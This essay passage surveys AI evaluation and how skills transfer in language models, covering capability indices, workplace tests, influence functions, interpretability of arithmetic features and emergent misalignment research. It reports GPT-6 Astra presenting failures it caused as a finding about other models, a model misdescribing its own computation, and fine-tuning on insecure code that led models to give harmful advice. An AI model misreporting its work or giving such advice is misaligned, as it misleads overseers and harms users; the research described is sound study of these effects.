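In factor analysis, researchers find dimensions first and name them afterwards. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead defined their dimensions first in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). They wrote scales for abilities such as attention and verbal comprehension, and for different kinds of knowledge, then had GPT-4o rate how much of each a test question demands.

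Plotting a model's success rate against the level of demand gives a curve for each ability, and the model's level is roughly where it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in science knowledge but only level 2 in attention. A question that needs level 3 in science and level 1 in attention should be easy for it, but a question with the same science set in a long, distracting text may not be. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to make such predictions from the ratings, including for questions the model had never attempted.

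The ratings address part of the complaint that identical elements are circular, because researchers can write down what a task needs before they see how anyone does on it, as with Singley and Anderson's list of editing rules. A model's profile also stays the same when other models join or leave the comparison, whereas a general factor can change.

But the ratings describe only the questions, so they don't show what a model learned in training. If a developer had trained a model heavily on one logic benchmark, its high score there would raise its estimated reasoning ability, and the program might overestimate how well it would do on unfamiliar logic problems. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by also rating how unusual each question is, since a model is more likely to have seen a common question in training. If a model failed much more often on unusual questions than on common ones that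 made the same demands in every other respect, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

### An index compared with a week's work

Epoch AI uses a single number for each model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind its Capabilities Index. They fitted the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 2 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it scores 88 percent.

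They estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the equation allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The estimated capabilities also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the length of software task a model can complete, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62 percent for the typical single benchmark. Both the capabilities and the task lengths rise over time, so some of this agreement may reflect release dates.

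Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Later models also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

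Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff grade each result against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and the score is the share of requirements met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65 percent in the October 2026 round, about what their similar index scores would suggest.

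The next month's results were different. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer versions of the two models were again roughly level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models compared met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

If one general ability largely determined success at work, two models with equal index scores should have performed more similarly than this. Epoch's work seems to require something the index doesn't measure, perhaps judgement about which findings matter. But the comparison covers only a few kinds of work at one organisation, so the gap could be much smaller or larger elsewhere, and the ranking can even change. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on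 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, though they judged it poor at software engineering.

Freelance projects provide a broader sample of paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges consider a model's work at least as good as a paid professional's on projects that include architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. These rates are low partly because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so a model that met 65 percent of the requirements on every project could score zero.

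The newest model's higher rate suggests that progress is not confined to exam questions. It would be hard to reach that rate by memorising answers, because the judges compare finished pieces of work and many different results could satisfy a client. But developers could have trained the model on similar projects, and the improvement might then be large for animation and small for a trade they left out.

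### A proof that nobody could copy

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

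The training data could not have contained a proof for the open problem, even in different words, because nobody had one. The computer check of the proof also rules out a lenient grader, which was a problem with some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. On these two points, a solved open problem is stronger evidence than any benchmark score.

The proof may combine techniques that already existed, since Claude had presumably trained on a great deal of published mathematics. Thorndike counted methods and general principles as elements, so a new proof built from old techniques would fit his theory. It would still be remarkable. If a proof needs ten techniques in the right order and there are 1,000 to choose from, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and nobody could memorise which one works for a problem that no one has solved. The ability to find good combinations might transfer widely,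 or it might work only in mathematics.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because people rarely announce the problems that a model failed to solve. Claude had human help, too. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A fairer measure of general skill would use open problems from many fields, chosen before anyone tried them, and record every attempt and how much help people gave.

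The list should include problems whose solutions a computer cannot check. Automatic checking lets a system fail many times without harm. If each attempt at a difficult step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 50,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, and the checker will find it. Much ordinary work has no such checker. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

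## Finding the shared elements inside a language model

A correlation between two tests does not show which elements they share. Thorndike could only infer shared elements from what people did, because he had no record of everything they had learned and could not look inside their brains. Researchers sometimes have a language model's training text and the network itself. They can then search the text for documents that helped the model give a particular answer, and search the network for parts the model uses in more than one task.

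### Estimating the influence of a document

The most direct way to find out whether a document helped is to remove it, train the model again from the start, and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

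Here f is the log probability the model gives the answer, and L is the model's error in predicting the document. The symbol ∇ means the rate at which each changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how the total training error curves around the trained parameters, which determines how far one document can move them when the model is also trained on all the others. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

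Suppose a model has one parameter, which training sets to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. If the error is half the squared distance from the average, then ∇L for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, and H is 1. Removing the 14 should therefore change the average by about −9/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4.

The estimate is much less reliable for a language model. H is far too large to calculate for billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to its minimum, but developers usually stop before then.

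### Documents with answers and documents with methods

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied influence functions to two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which asked for a short calculation like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line or the solution of an equation. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

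| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

(The paper also says that it found the answer to a reasoning question only twice. Two out of 40 would be 5 percent, but either figure is far below 55.)

The 5 million documents did contain some of the answers needed for the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500.

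The documents that ranked highly often showed a method. The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents giving this method as code or a formula were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of them was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

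These results match the old distinction between identities of substance and identities of procedure. The factual answers depended more on shared substance, and the reasoning answers more on shared procedure. Few people would want to filter out the JavaScript function, because they hope models will learn from such documents.

The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so rarer documents containing the worked answers could have been more influential. Ruis and colleagues think models are unlikely to need rare documents for such simple arithmetic, but they can't rule it out. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. If that data included worked slope problems, the models may have learned part of the method from it.

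### Checking the rankings by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies of this kind, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not verify that the highly ranked documents contained what the model needed. Sindlinger's team trained small models on a collection of text, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full text could handle the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and influence functions should rank those sentences near the top.

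On average they did, but the individual rankings were often wrong. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 percent in the model with the most training data, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent.

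Some of these apparent mistakes may be real influences that the researchers had not listed. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports this explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing influential sentences that lacked the relevant pattern harmed the model's grammar more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

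The rank of any single document is therefore not very reliable. Ruis and colleagues' main result is more reliable because it compares many questions, but the method could still be worse at finding answers to arithmetic questions than to factual ones. A step such as 3 × 7 = 21 may take up a few tokens in a document about something else, while a page about Mount Everest repeats its subject throughout. A better test would be to train one model without the slope documents and another without the same number of random documents, and compare them.

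Such tests take a lot of computation. Retraining to check the influences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on one of the processors used for training. Even without retraining, ranking all of a model's training data for one question takes about as much computation as training the model did. Several competing methods also exist, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the one that best suits a desired claim.

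### The same addition in different tasks

Finding an influential document doesn't show what the model learned from it, so researchers look inside the network for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular kind of input. They then strengthen, weaken or replace a feature and see whether the model's answer changes as expected.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another set handled the last digits exactly, and included a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two sets gave 95.

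The same last-digit feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding the last digits.

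Asking the model would not have revealed this feature. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is not what they found in the network.

With these methods, Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. They traced the steps in a simplified copy of the model, then tested the main steps in the original.

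A shared feature is not evidence of transfer, because the model saw sums and citations during the same training and both could have helped to build the feature. To show transfer, researchers would have to train a model further on sums alone and check whether its citations improved.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses some of the same neurons, the network's basic units, for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire's article about the same research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, explains that the model represents a number by its remainders, so 14 is represented by a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. A different group of neurons adds each remainder.

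Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in one layer of the model. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86 percent. When the researchers copied the activity for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model often answered "February".

The model could still fail when the shared part worked. It got some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, even though its internal activity often contained the correct sum (30 in this example). It had trouble converting the sum to a month. Someone who knew only that the two tasks shared an adding mechanism would have overestimated how well the model would answer the month questions.

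### Shared parts that need adjusting

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, performs two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to someone, and it has to complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the other, it reads about three objects of different colours and has to name the colour of one of them.

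The researchers looked for the most important attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one word to another. The two tasks shared 25 of 32 of these heads, or 78 percent. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to select which earlier word to copy. It always preferred the right name in the first task but chose the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time in the second.

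In the names task, some heads steer the model away from the name it should not copy. The same heads were active in the colour task, but they gave no clear signal about which colours to avoid. When the researchers adjusted four heads to work more as they do with names, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7 percent. The model already had useful heads but did not use them well without the adjustment, like the people who knew the general's story but needed a hint to apply it.

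### Sums in digits and sums in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from 2026 that shared parts can predict performance, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two". For each format, they found the 1 percent of a model's units that contributed most to its answers, and called this set of units a circuit. Overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units in one circuit are also in the other.

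| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Models did best in the format whose circuit overlapped most with the one for digits. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, although the correlation for Italian could be due to chance. These correlations could arise because better models score higher on both measures, so the results for individual sums are more informative. In 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit contributed more to English sums that the model got right than to those it got wrong.

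The answer was almost always wrong when the digit circuit contributed little, and more often right, though far from always, when it contributed a lot. The method is therefore better at predicting failure than success, which is consistent with the model that added months correctly but then named the wrong month.

This is close to what Singley and Anderson did with text editors, since researchers can identify the circuit from sums written in digits and measure its use in sums written in words without grading any answers. But the model must attempt the sums in words first, so the method doesn't predict how much further practice with digits would help. In the one model where the researchers compared them, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correct answers about as well as circuit overlap in English and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues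 also say they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy.

The amount of overlap depends on how many units researchers count. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a small core of neurons shared by symbols, computer code and word problems, while less important neurons were more specific to one format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that when two tasks both require a yes or no, the parts they share may only be processing the answer.

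### From insecure code to harmful advice

In the cases so far, careful thought about the tasks could have revealed the shared element, but almost nobody would have guessed the result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests.

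It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. On a set of questions chosen to reveal such behaviour, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were malicious or encouraged harm, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

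Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. Because the code was identical in the third control, the code alone cannot be the shared element. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the code seems to express, since giving someone flawed code without warning is harmful and giving it on request may not be.

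Surface features still had an effect. Asking the fine-tuned models to answer in a Python template, which made the questions more like the training examples, raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had given none before.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found the same effect after training it on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, and strengthened each one in the original model to see which made it misaligned.

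The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and they also behave badly in other ways. Further training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the harmful answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5 percent.

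The shift towards bad characters may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a second process also contributes, and Betley and colleagues still describe the cause as an open question.

### Can the element come first?

Thorndike's elements included ideas about aims, so his theory can accommodate a shared bad intention. But researchers found the toxic persona feature only after seeing the misaligned answers, so calling it the shared element is open to the old charge of circularity.

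Once Wang and colleagues had found the feature, it gave some advance warning of misalignment. They mixed correct and incorrect fine-tuning examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was incorrect, but the feature was already more active at 5 percent. Someone could have used it to predict the problem before it showed up in behaviour, provided they knew which of the 2.1 million features to watch. When the researchers searched using only the fine-tuning examples, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the feature was still among the 100 that had risen most, though they would have had to recognise its importance from that list.

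Knowing the shared element also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction about the effect of training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with features of this kind. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. A filter based on the feature alone would therefore flag many documents that do little harm.

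*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) comes closer to naming elements in advance. The researchers picked out features that seemed to help models generalize after reinforcement learning, then tested them on two benchmarks they had not used to choose them, one on logic and one on everyday physical knowledge. Switching the features off lowered the trained models' scores, and strengthening them raised the original models' scores. But the researchers measured these effects on selected questions where generalization mattered most, so the effect on a whole benchmark could be much smaller.

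All of this work requires access to the network, which the companies behind the leading models rarely give to outsiders. A less demanding approach uses only the model's behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model shows a trained character trait in one subject often predicts the rate in another. But researchers must first fit the relationship for that pair of subjects, which means measuring the transfer in some models before predicting it in others.
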